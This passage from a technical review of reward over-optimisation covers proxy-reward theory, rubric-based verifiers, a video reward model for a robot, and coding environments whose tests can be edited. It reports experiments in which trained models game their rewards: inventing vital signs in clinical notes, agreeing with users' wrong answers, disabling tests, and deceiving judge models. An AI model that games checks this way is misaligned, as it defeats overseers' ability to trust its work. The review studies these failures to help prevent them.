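Rarity gives little protection because the tilt is exponential in β. The odds of a bad output start at 1 to 999 and become even when β is log 999, or about 6.9. Best-of-n sampling would reach even odds with about 700 candidates. If the bad output were ten times rarer, β would only have to rise to 9.2.

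In this example the true reward falls from the start, because whenever the proxy scores one output above another, the ranking is wrong. Most proxies rank at least some outputs correctly.

### Five outputs and two proxies

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* works through a slightly richer case with five possible outputs.

| Output | Starting probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
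|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A overrates the two rarest outputs, and proxy B overrates the commonest. Applying the tilt formula gives these average true rewards:

| β | Trained on proxy A | Trained on proxy B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
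| 2 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.09 |

The derivative of the average true reward with respect to β explains both columns. It equals the covariance between the proxy and the true reward over the current policy's outputs. At the start, proxy A correlates at 0.93 with the true reward, so training on it raises the average true reward. By β = 20 the policy almost always produces c, d or e, which proxy A ranks in the reverse order of their true reward.

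A modest sample of labelled outputs would reveal the problem with proxy B, because its correlation is −0.43 at the start. The same sample would make proxy A look trustworthy, because its errors on the starting policy's outputs average less than 0.01.

Restricting how far the policy can move helps only against errors that are far from the starting policy. The paper also includes a narrower family of policies, as a rough stand-in for changing a prompt instead of a model's weights. With the largest change allowed, the true reward ends at 0.60 under proxy A, well above its starting level, but at 0.04 under proxy B. Even a small divergence can be harmful if it shifts probability towards an error that is already common.

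### Four curve shapes for best-of-n

Khalaf and colleagues classify how the true reward can change as best-of-n considers more candidates. They rank the starting policy's outputs by proxy score and define t(u) as the true reward at position u, where u runs from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. Their classification uses the slope of t at the two ends.

| True reward as n grows | Slope at the bottom | Slope at the top |
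|---|---|---|
| Rises throughout | Zero or positive | Zero or positive |
| Rises, then falls ("reward hacking") | Positive | Negative |
| Falls, then rises ("reward grokking") | Negative | Positive |
| Falls throughout | Zero or negative | Zero or negative |

The counterexample in the previous section showed that other shapes are possible if t changes direction more than once. The condition at the bottom can also fail when t changes direction only once. The true reward rises from 0.1 to 0.9 going up proxy B's ranking and then drops to 0 for output a, so the table predicts a rise followed by a fall. But going from n = 1 to n = 2 already lowers the average true reward from 0.31 to 0.18. The proof of this condition works only when nearly all the chosen outputs come from the very bottom of the ranking, which would require n to be close to zero, and best-of-n starts at n = 1.

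The covariance between u and t(u) is a better test for the first step. Choosing the better of two candidates gives position u a weight of 2u, so the gain over a single candidate is twice this covariance. For large n, the slope at the top does determine the direction, as long as it isn't zero.

If the curve has a single peak, Khalaf and colleagues' method, HedgeTune, can find the n at which it occurs, using a sample of outputs with known true rewards. It can also tune a softer selection rule, which picks each candidate with a probability that rises exponentially with its score. In one test, they generated 60,000 replies to a single prompt and used a proxy that was wrong only about the top 5%. With about 50 or more candidates, the tuned soft rule had a true reward about 10% higher than plain best-of-n. Developers can't use HedgeTune without some true rewards to calibrate it.

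*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with checkable answers, first rose and then fell as ordinary best-of-n used more candidates. With the paper's alternative, which is based on pessimism about uncertain rewards, accuracy kept improving.

### Errors with heavy tails

In the one-in-a-thousand example, a high share of bad outputs comes with a high KL divergence. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that some proxies allow a worse outcome, in which the proxy reward becomes arbitrarily high while the divergence stays close to zero.

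This happens when the proxy reward has a heavy tail under the starting policy, meaning that the probability of exceeding t eventually shrinks more slowly than exp(−at) for every a > 0. Suppose a new policy differs from the starting policy only in that it produces proxy rewards above t with probability 10/t. The average proxy reward then rises by at least about 10, however large t is. The table gives the KL divergence between the two policies for a heavy tail, where the starting policy exceeds t with probability 1/t³, and for a light tail, where that probability is exp(−t).

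| t | New probability of exceeding t | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, pursuing rarer and more extreme rewards requires less and less divergence from the starting policy. In the last row, only one reply in a thousand has changed, so the average true value barely changes unless that reply is extraordinarily good or bad. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true value has a light tail, its average approaches the starting level as the divergence approaches zero. By the definitions used here, this is a stall relative to the starting policy, even though the proxy rises without limit.

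The tilt formula fails for a heavy-tailed reward because Z, the starting policy's average of exp(βr), is infinite at any β above zero. The penalised objective then has no maximum.

Light-tailed errors are harmless if they are also independent of the true value. If the proxy reward is V + X, where V is the true value and X the error, the tilt splits into two factors, exp(βV) and exp(βX), which act separately. The true value rises exactly as it would if V were the reward, and the error only adds to the KL divergence. This extends the first section's example of normally distributed noise to other light-tailed errors.

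Kwa and colleagues obtain similar results for an optimiser that accepts any output scoring above a threshold. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of accepted outputs approaches its starting level as the threshold rises. At any finite threshold the average is above that level, because a higher true value always makes an output more likely to pass. The average must therefore rise and then fall, so over-optimisation occurs even though the errors are independent.

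### Whether real reward models have heavy tails

The theorem shows that such policies exist, not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed penalty strength, the proxy reward and the divergence would more likely both grow, and the true value might also improve. They are more worried about training that adjusts the penalty to hold the divergence at a target. Once the model has found an exploit, making it more extreme raises the proxy reward but adds little divergence, while improving ordinary replies uses up some of the divergence allowed.

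Two open reward models, one based on Pythia with 1.4 billion parameters and the other called Starling with seven billion, each scored 30,000 strings of random tokens. Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed, except for Starling's scores on random strings, which were ambiguous.

Random sampling rarely reaches the far end of a tail, so the researchers also searched for strings that Starling would score highly. The best string scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary Llama text. But Llama was so unlikely to write it that using it in 1% of replies would require a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. A more powerful search might find something worse, and results from two models this old are weak evidence about current ones.

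If reward models have light tails, something else must cause the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors depend on the true value, V. In their example, V has a standard normal distribution. The proxy equals V when V is below −1 or above 1, and otherwise adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 2. The errors have light tails and average zero at every level of V, yet most very high scores go to mediocre outputs with large positive errors. Outputs that score above 1 have an average true value of about 0.74, while those that score above 4 average only 0.32. Kwa and colleagues say that the average approaches 0 as the threshold rises further. It approaches 1, because noisy outputs with V near 1 need a slightly smaller error to pass the threshold. Either way, the average true value does not keep growing, as it would if these light-tailed errors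 were independent of V.

Capping the reward rules out the heavy-tailed failure, but the cap can itself be a flaw. A stock-trading agent, for example, would have no reason to avoid enormous losses if the reward treated them like moderate ones. A cap also doesn't prevent the failure in the one-in-a-thousand example, because the proxy reward there never exceeds 1.

### Labelling the outputs that training will favour

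A developer with a small budget for expert labels could use them to correct the proxy before training. Dandapanthula and colleagues ask which outputs the experts should see. Let h be the true reward, r the corrected proxy and ρ the distribution from which the labelled outputs come. They prove that the loss from training on r instead of h is at most

(β/2) × C × Var_ρ(h − r).

The loss here includes the KL penalty. The variance measures the error that remains on the kind of output that was labelled. C is the largest factor by which an output's probability under the trained policy, the ideal policy or any policy on the path between them exceeds its probability under ρ. If the labelled outputs in the one-in-a-thousand example come from the starting policy and don't include the bad output, C is about 957 at β = 10, because training raises that output's probability from 0.1% to 96%.

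The proposed method samples from a distribution called the envelope. Each output's probability in the envelope is proportional to the highest probability it could have after training on any reward within a set distance of the current proxy. One way to draw from the envelope is to train a model on the uncorrected proxy, generate outputs from that model, and keep the improbable ones more often. The method assumes that the true reward also lies within the set distance of the proxy, which a developer usually can't verify.

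In their main test, Qwen3-4B wrote clinical notes from transcripts of medical visits, and Qwen3-8B, the proxy, scored them for completeness. This encouraged Qwen3-4B to invent details. In one visit, the doctor said only that the vital signs looked normal, but the note listed a blood pressure of 120/80 and other precise readings. The proxy gave the note full marks. GPT-5.6 Terra, a stronger model used in place of physicians, counted six invented values.

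For each method, Dandapanthula and colleagues chose eight notes for labelling, had another model rewrite the scoring instructions based on the labels, and trained the note-writer on the revised scores. The results after 128 updates are averages over three runs.

| | Before training | Labels on ordinary notes | Labels on envelope notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness (original proxy) | 0.830 | 0.875 | 0.852 |
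| Quality (GPT-5.6 Terra) | 0.651 | 0.563 | 0.658 |
| Notes with three or more invented vital signs | 1.6% | 19.8% | 1.0% |

With labels on ordinary notes, completeness rose and quality fell, which is over-optimisation by the standard of the reference model. The envelope labels prevented this, but they barely improved quality over the untrained model. One of the three runs produced 26 of the 38 notes with severe inventions in the middle column, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The labels may have made a difference because the revised instructions based on envelope notes required the lowest score for any invented reading, while the others only called for a reduced or capped score.

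In the second test, the researchers avoided training noise by calculating the optimised policy from the tilt formula with β = 4. Qwen3.8-27B answered 58 trivia questions after a user had suggested a wrong answer, and could choose only between that answer and the correct one. The researchers designed the proxy to reward agreement with the user. The model's error rate was 3.1% before optimisation and 37.7% after optimisation on the uncorrected proxy. Correcting the proxy with 256 labels on ordinary answers still left the error rate above 33%, because 97% of those labels went to correct answers. Using 256 envelope labels instead reduced it to 2.1%.

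The researchers also tried a simpler method, labelling unfiltered outputs of the model trained on the uncorrected proxy, and it did about as well as the envelope. In the clinical task, after 64 updates, it gave a quality of 0.680, compared with 0.666 for the envelope, and fewer unsupported claims. In the trivia task, its error rate after 256 labels was 4.8%. The envelope had a large advantage only in a simulation with four bad outputs that the proxy overrated to different degrees. There, the trained model mostly produced the most overrated one, so the labels missed the other three. For the clinical task, then, most of the benefit came from labelling the kinds of output that the flawed proxy encourages. Retraining a reward model on a policy's latest outputs, as Wolf and colleagues did, uses the same idea.

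### Telling excellent answers from good ones

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) also conclude in *Chasing the Tail* that a proxy's accuracy matters most near the top. They rank outputs from 0 to 1 and use the rank as the reward. At β = 10, the tilted policy draws 63% of its outputs from the top tenth of the proxy's ranking and less than 1% from the bottom half.

With a perfect proxy, training raises the average true rank from 0.5 to 0.900 at β = 10. If the proxy reverses the order of the bottom half of the outputs, the average still reaches 0.898. If it reverses the top half instead, the average peaks at about 0.63 near β = 4.5 and falls to 0.595 by β = 10.

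Zhang and colleagues describe the critical region as the best outputs, but the tilt depends on the outputs that the proxy ranks highest. These two sets differ if a terrible output gets a top score. A proxy could order all the excellent answers correctly and still fail because of one such output, like the invented blood pressure. Making the proxy better at distinguishing among good answers would not necessarily remove that error.

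Their experiments address the first problem. For each prompt, GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that a second model checks one by one. GPT-4.1 then compared pairs of strong answers from other models and added criteria to tell them apart. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base on the resulting scores. The table gives results for medical questions. Win rates are measured against Qwen3-8B, and the last two columns show how often the rubric agreed with GPT-4.1 about which of two answers was better. The stronger answers came from Qwen3-8B and the weaker ones from the untrained base model.

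| Rubric | Win rate | Agreement on stronger answers | Agreement on weaker answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 21.7% | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| Refined with one good pair | 22.4% | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| Refined with one great pair | 26.5% | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Refined with four great pairs | 31.4% | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Refined with four great and diverse pairs | 34.4% | 47.9% | 69.8% |

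Ties counted as errors here, so agreement below 50% does not mean worse than chance. The second and third rows support the theory best, since each rubric was refined once. The great pair helped more with stronger answers and less with weaker ones, and it led to a better policy. The last two rows fit less well, because the more diverse pairs improved the win rate while agreement on stronger answers fell slightly.

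GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates, so the trained models may have learnt its preferences. Even with GPT-4.1 as the judge, refining the rubrics only delayed over-optimisation. In longer training runs on medical questions, the win rate began to collapse after about 60 steps with the original rubrics and after about 160 with the most refined ones.

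## Rubrics and AI judges as rewards

The rubrics that Zhang and colleagues refined belong to a wider method for training language models on questions with no single checkable answer. Each question has its own weighted criteria, such as listing three symptoms or advising the user to see a doctor. The language model that checks them is called the verifier or judge, and the reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

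R = Σ wₖgₖ / Σ wₖ,

where wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and gₖ is 1 if the verifier considers it met and 0 otherwise. With weights of 5, 3 and 2, an answer that meets the first and last criteria earns 0.7. Some rubrics also give credit for avoiding faults.

Rubrics give partial credit for open-ended answers, much as the scores did for nearly correct SQL queries. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that a rubric with a single criterion, such as matching the known answer, reduces to an exact-match reward. Longer rubrics can fail because the verifier misjudges whether an answer meets a criterion or because the rubric omits something that matters. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* counts both as proxy error, but a better verifier can correct only the misjudgements.

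### A weak verifier and a strong one

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied the two causes separately. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions, with rubrics from RubricHub, an automatically generated collection. In each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and another used GPT-OSS-120B, which is stronger and more expensive. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers against the same rubrics, but its grades were not used in training. The panel's unanimous verdicts determined the reference reward.

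On the untrained model's answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of the medical criteria and 76% of the science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both subjects. With the weak verifier, the training reward rose until the end of training or nearly so, but the reference reward levelled off around halfway through. The table also gives scores on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians.

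| Measure and verifier | Before training | Peak | Step 450 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference reward, medical, weak | 0.246 | 0.379 | 0.360 |
| Reference reward, science, weak | 0.302 | 0.357 | 0.353 |
| HealthBench, weak | 0.214 | 0.293 | 0.277 |
| HealthBench, strong | 0.214 | 0.319 | 0.316 |

After its peak at step 200, the medical model trained with the weak verifier lost about a fifth of its HealthBench gain (the paper reports a quarter). This is over-optimisation, though the model still finished well above its starting point. Each result comes from one training run.

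To see what the policy was still learning, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at criteria that the verifier credited at one checkpoint but not at the previous one, 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel members reject. With the weak verifier, it rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong verifier, it stayed at 15–21% in medicine and 19–28% in science. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise under the weak verifier.

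The rise may partly reflect the fact that the rate doesn't subtract credits the model loses. Once real improvement stops, a larger share of the new credits will come from unmet criteria on which the verifier's verdict varies from one answer to the next. The decline on HealthBench is better evidence that quality fell.

### Three recurring mistakes

The four runs produced 53,447 wrong credits. GPT-5.4 described the reason for each, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three main types. One real criterion requires the answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. The answers below are invented examples of how a verifier could wrongly mark this criterion as met.

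- Half-met compound criteria (36.0% of cases): the answer gives the increase but does not mention the dilution.
- Implicit content counted as explicit (34.6%): the answer says that mild anaemia is common in pregnancy, and the verifier infers the rest.
- Loose topical matches (29.4%): the answer says only that pregnancy affects the blood.

The grading instructions required the verifier to reject a criterion unless the answer met every part of it, so mistakes of the first type are failures to follow the instructions. The strong verifier made about a seventh as many mistakes as the weak one, with nearly the same proportion of each type.

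### Planted flaws and a second strong judge

Ordinary verifiers have many flaws, so it is hard to tell which one a model is exploiting. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore planted known flaws. They trained Qwen3-4B on a judge's ordinary score plus a bonus of 0.5 for answers with a chosen feature: particular words, a blessing, self-praise or a set format. They tried each feature on two groups of tasks.

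Reward hacking appeared in six of the eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. It tended to start earlier when the rewarded feature had been more common among good answers at the start of training. Self-praise was more common among poor answers, and the model took over 450 steps to exploit it in both groups. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8, and training without a bonus raised the score to 47.4. Training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1, but models that exploited the words or the blessing still finished slightly above the untrained model.

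This controlled test of the first cause does not repeat the earlier experiment, but it confirms that a flaw in the judge is enough to produce the divergence. It can't show how often real judges have such flaws, because the researchers chose the flaws and the size of the bonus. *OPD Before RL* (2026) found a similar problem without planting a flaw. Some answers contained claims that they were correct or satisfied the rubric, and their scores fell when a judge regraded them under instructions not to reward such claims alone.

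*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a replication, although the two teams share one member, Yunzhong He, and both include researchers at Scale AI. Yang and Guo's team trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the stronger judge. On hard HealthBench questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the verifier's score rose to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak.

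Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in either judge would shift its curve up or down but could not make one curve fall while the other rose. They acknowledge that a judge whose errors change with the policy could produce that pattern. As a remedy, they ignore a random part of the rubric at each step, so that a trick aimed at one criterion is not always rewarded. Ignoring about half the criteria reduced the fall on science questions from 21.5 to 16.4 points.

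### A warning from the model's own probabilities

Checking every criterion with three frontier models is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper diagnostic, the self-internalization gap, which needs no judge:

1. Put the rubric in the trained model's instructions and generate ten answers to each test question.
2. Calculate the average log-probability per token that the model gives these answers when it can see the rubric.
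3. Calculate the same average when the model sees only the question.
4. Subtract the first average from the second.

If a typical token has a probability of 0.5 with the rubric and 0.4 without it, the gap is log(0.4/0.5), or about −0.22. A gap near zero means the model writes much the same answers with or without the rubric. The answers written with the rubric make a useful target because the model can already satisfy a rubric that it is shown. Before training, the medical model had a reference reward of 0.75 with the rubric and 0.25 without it.

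In all four runs, the gap correlated with the reference reward at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. With the weak verifier, the gap stopped closing midway through training, when the training reward still gave no reason to stop training. Across three policy sizes, stopping at the gap's peak lost at most 0.13 percentage points of reference reward, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 for stopping at the training reward's peak.

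The diagnostic cannot detect an omission from the rubric, because it measures progress towards answers that satisfy the rubric. With the strong verifier, the gap kept closing until the end of training, even though judges without the rubric rated the answers as worse than before.

### When the rubric leaves something out

The panel compared the untrained medical model with the final model from the strong-verifier run. The three judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. Their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show where the answers had changed.

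| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% rewarded the absence of errors or other faults. During training, the share of presence criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers nearly tripled in length. For a given question, answers that met more presence criteria contained more false claims, but not a higher proportion of them, so the longer answers seem to have contained more mistakes mainly because they made more claims. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether adding negative criteria would prevent this.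 In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) also find that some aspects of quality decline while the total rubric score rises.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes the problem to the weighted sum rather than to omissions. If a correct decision about urgent care and a reminder to drink water carry equal weight, a model can make up for missing the first by adding the second. The paper tests this with edited versions of the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

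The paper then trained Qwen3-4B with several ways of combining the criteria. Both scores below use HealthBench. The coverage score uses the criteria for each question, and the appropriateness score uses general criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
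| Same criteria, in groups that must hold together | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with conditions for failure | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Changing the sum clearly helped, while making the answers 42% shorter barely did. But even the best alternatives recovered less than 40% of the lost appropriateness. The paper therefore goes too far in claiming that the medical criteria are not to blame, especially since it notes that no criterion forbade burying the decision under unrequested material.

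### Which judge should count

The judges without a rubric are not neutral either, because Mahmoud and colleagues told them to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The judges' scale for factual correctness is also based on the number of errors rather than the proportion of claims that are wrong, which puts long answers at a disadvantage. These priorities may be sensible for medical advice, but they add penalties that the rubrics lack.

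Judges without a rubric can also contradict each other. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two such judges compared the untrained model's answers with those of the model trained on the weighted sum. The table gives the share of decided comparisons that the untrained model won.

| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |

The science result depends entirely on which of these judges is used, but the medical result does not. More accurate judges may not resolve this, because a policy can learn to exploit them too. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found that policies trained with reasoning judges earned high scores from a separate gold-standard judge by learning to deceive it.

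For medical advice, appropriateness is arguably closer to the true objective than coverage, because an answer that includes the instruction to call an ambulance still fails the patient if the instruction is hard to find. A language model still has to apply those criteria, though. The one used here, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, agreed with physicians almost as well as they agreed with each other (0.62 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect), but the gap was wider on complex responses (0.45 against 0.57). Having doctors or patients compare the trained and untrained models' answers would be a more direct test, but neither study did this.

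### A robot that opens the wrong drawer

Training can also multiply the errors of a reward model that scores video instead of text. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward came from Robometer, a model that estimates from eight video frames whether the robot has completed the instructed task. Before training, the robot succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the upper drawer instead in 14.1%. The table shows how training changed these rates, in percentage points.

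| Reward | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Simulator's record of task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer, with the other drawers put back | +14.1 | +1.9 |

Robometer had looked reliable. On the untrained robot's attempts, it gave a random success a higher score than a random failure 85% of the time. This figure, known as the AUROC, is an average over different kinds of failure:

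0.850 ≈ 0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914.

Wrong-drawer attempts made up 17% of the failures, and Robometer ranked successes above them 53.9% of the time, barely better than chance. Most of the other failures made little progress and were easy to recognise.

The tilt formula from the previous section explains why both outcomes became more common. At the start of optimisation, an outcome's share changes at the rate

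share × (its average reward − the overall average reward).

Robometer gave successes an average reward of 0.64 and wrong-drawer attempts 0.61, both far above the overall average of 0.32. Both therefore became more common, while the other failures became rarer.

Developers can check this before training by labelling and scoring a few hundred attempts from the starting policy, if they know what kind of failure to look for. In a stacking task, Luo and colleagues predicted which of three layouts would lead the robot to stack the wrong block more often. The wrong-block rate rose from 20% to 69% in that layout and fell to zero in the other two. On a physical robot, training with Robometer raised wrong-drawer failures from 8.3% to 24.2%. The fix in the last row of the drawer table returns the other drawers to their original positions in the simulator before Robometer scores the attempt, so moving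 them earns no reward.

Training on Robometer improved the true objective if that objective is the success rate alone. If opening the wrong drawer is as bad as opening the right one is good, the net change was −0.7 points, compared with +12.3 for training on the simulator's record.

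## Coding tasks in which the tests can be gamed

Developers often train coding models by rewarding programs that pass a set of tests. This reward seems more objective than a rubric or a video critic, but a model that can read or edit the tests can earn it either by solving the problem or by satisfying the tests without solving it. Several research groups have built environments that allow both. They base the proxy reward on the tests and use a second check, which plays no part in training, to approximate the true objective.

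*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways to detect cheating on programming problems: hidden tests, a language model acting as judge, and a program that detected edits to the test files. The judge was highly effective in clear-cut cases, and the hidden tests added little to detection. Failing the hidden tests is also poor evidence of cheating, because an honest attempt with a bug can fail them too.

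### A puzzle with an editable test

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this difficulty by using an arithmetic puzzle. The model must combine a set of numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. For example, it can make 26 from 3, 5 and 7 with 3 × 7 + 5. One file contains the puzzle with a blank for the answer, and another contains the test. The model can change both files.

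The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes. The true reward is 1 if the answer solves the original puzzle, which a computer can check exactly with almost no computation. An attempt counts as cheating if it earns the proxy reward but not the true reward.

Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight models with GRPO on the proxy reward, plus a small reward for correct formatting. Only two, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learnt to cheat. The other six got better at the puzzle, even though the reward had an obvious loophole.

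Developers often begin with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers from a stronger one. The researchers collected about 16,000 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. But o4-mini had sometimes cheated when it could not solve a puzzle, and filtering by the proxy reward could not remove those answers. Fewer than 200 of the examples, about 1.2%, were cheats of this kind.

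The researchers took the models that had not learnt to cheat, fine-tuned them on these examples, and repeated the reinforcement learning. The models still almost never cheated at first, but several began to within 100 steps, and Qwen2.5-7B eventually cheated on 96% of test puzzles. Qwen3-8B also reached a very high rate, while Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20% and Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero. In some models that cheated, the true reward had already levelled off. Others stopped producing correct solutions they had previously found, which is over-optimisation by an exact measure of the true objective.

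When the bad examples were removed from its fine-tuning data, Qwen2.5-7B hardly ever cheated during the same reinforcement learning and solved about 78% of the puzzles. This is the best evidence that the examples caused the cheating. They also seem to have influenced how the model cheated. The model fine-tuned on them disabled the test, as o4-mini had done. Qwen2.5-3B, which discovered how to cheat without them, changed the puzzle into one it could solve.

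### How many bad examples it takes

Khalifa and colleagues tested whether the more resistant models had seen too few bad examples. They fine-tuned three small models on sets of 2,000 answers, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats. Llama-3.2-3B ended up cheating about 80% of the time with all three sets, though it took longer with the 5% set. Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% with the 5% set and roughly half with the others.

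The 5% set contained only 100 cheats, about half as many as the original examples, yet it made Llama-3.2-3B far more likely to cheat. The proportion of cheats therefore seems to matter more than their number, although the two experiments also used different amounts of fine-tuning.

More surprisingly, Qwen2.5-3B cheated about 60% of the time with reinforcement learning alone, more than after fine-tuning on any of the contaminated sets. One possible reason is that the sets consisted mostly of correct solutions, which would have made it easier to solve the tasks honestly.

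Cheating also carried over to HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that a language-model judge considered cheating rose from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B. These figures may exaggerate the change because they exclude solutions that failed. For example, if a model produced 76 honest passes and 4 cheats in 100 attempts before training, and 16 honest passes and 4 cheats in 100 attempts afterwards, the share would rise from 5% to 20% even though the model cheated no more often.

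### Exploits that training did not find

Models trained with reinforcement learning can fail to find exploits even when many exist. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes an environment with about 750 programming problems and 26 types of exploit. Each type has its own flawed checker, and a secure checker provides the true reward. The problem descriptions include hints that a model could in principle use to work out the flaw.

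The researchers trained Qwen 3 models, mainly with 8 and 14 billion parameters, in many ways. The models learnt to cheat very slowly or not at all unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. Many of the apparent cheats in one run were genuine attempts with bugs that the flawed checker had missed.

Fine-tuning helped to separate the ability to cheat from the tendency to cheat. EleutherAI fine-tuned several models on 371 examples covering 13 types of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS 20B still cheated in about 25% of cases, but Qwen 3 32B did so in fewer than 5%.

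Other researchers trained a smaller Qwen 3 model, Qwen3-4B, on programming problems in which its code could replace the function that ran the tests. Before training, the model tried to replace the function in only 0.09% of attempts. In every run without a safeguard, it learned the exploit within about 80 to 100 steps, and the trained models cheated on about 79% of test problems.

The same exploit worked on all of these problems, and the prompt named the function. EleutherAI's models had much less practice at each of their 26 types. This could explain the different outcomes if, as EleutherAI suspects, Qwen 3 models do not readily generalise cheating from one problem to another.

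### When cheating takes over

These experiments suggest that a model learns to game the tests only if it tries the exploit during training and its honest attempts fail often enough to make cheating more rewarding. Whether it tries the exploit depends partly on what it learnt earlier.

A simple model shows how the conditions interact. Suppose cheating always earns a reward of 1, while an honest attempt succeeds with probability q and so earns q on average. If training acts on the choice between these strategies in the way the tilt formula describes for single outputs, it multiplies the odds of cheating by

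exp(β(1 − q)),

where β is again the optimisation pressure. The table gives the share of attempts that are cheats after training with β = 10, assuming that q stays fixed.

| Cheating before training | q = 20% | q = 50% | q = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 60% | 3% |
| 0.01% | 23% | 1.5% | 0.03% |

A few bad examples can therefore have a large effect when the task is hard and almost none when it is easy. In real training, q usually rises as the model learns, so the result depends partly on whether the model learns to solve the task faster than it learns to cheat.

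The formula also assumes that rare exploits appear in the sample. At a rate of 0.09%, with 256 attempts per step, an exploit appears about once every four steps, so Qwen3-4B had many chances to learn it. If the rate had been one in a million, the 51,200 attempts in a full run would have had only about a 5% chance of including one.

Llama-3.1-8B was given the same bad examples as Qwen2.5-7B and trained on the same puzzles, but it never learnt to cheat. This remains unexplained, though Khalifa and colleagues suggest that differences in its earlier training may be responsible.

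### Penalties and imperfect detectors

One remedy that Khalifa and colleagues tested was to penalise detected cheats, which then earned 1 − p instead of 1. By the reasoning above, honest attempts are more rewarding only if q is greater than 1 − p. With a penalty of 0.75, the model must solve more than a quarter of the puzzles honestly before cheating is discouraged, and with a penalty of 0.25, more than three quarters. In the experiment, larger penalties did work better, and all of them kept Qwen2.5-7B's cheating below 20% while its true reward continued to improve.

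Telling the model not to tamper with the tests reduced cheating faster but damaged its performance. With the stricter of two such prompts, the true reward fell to zero, meaning the model had stopped solving puzzles.

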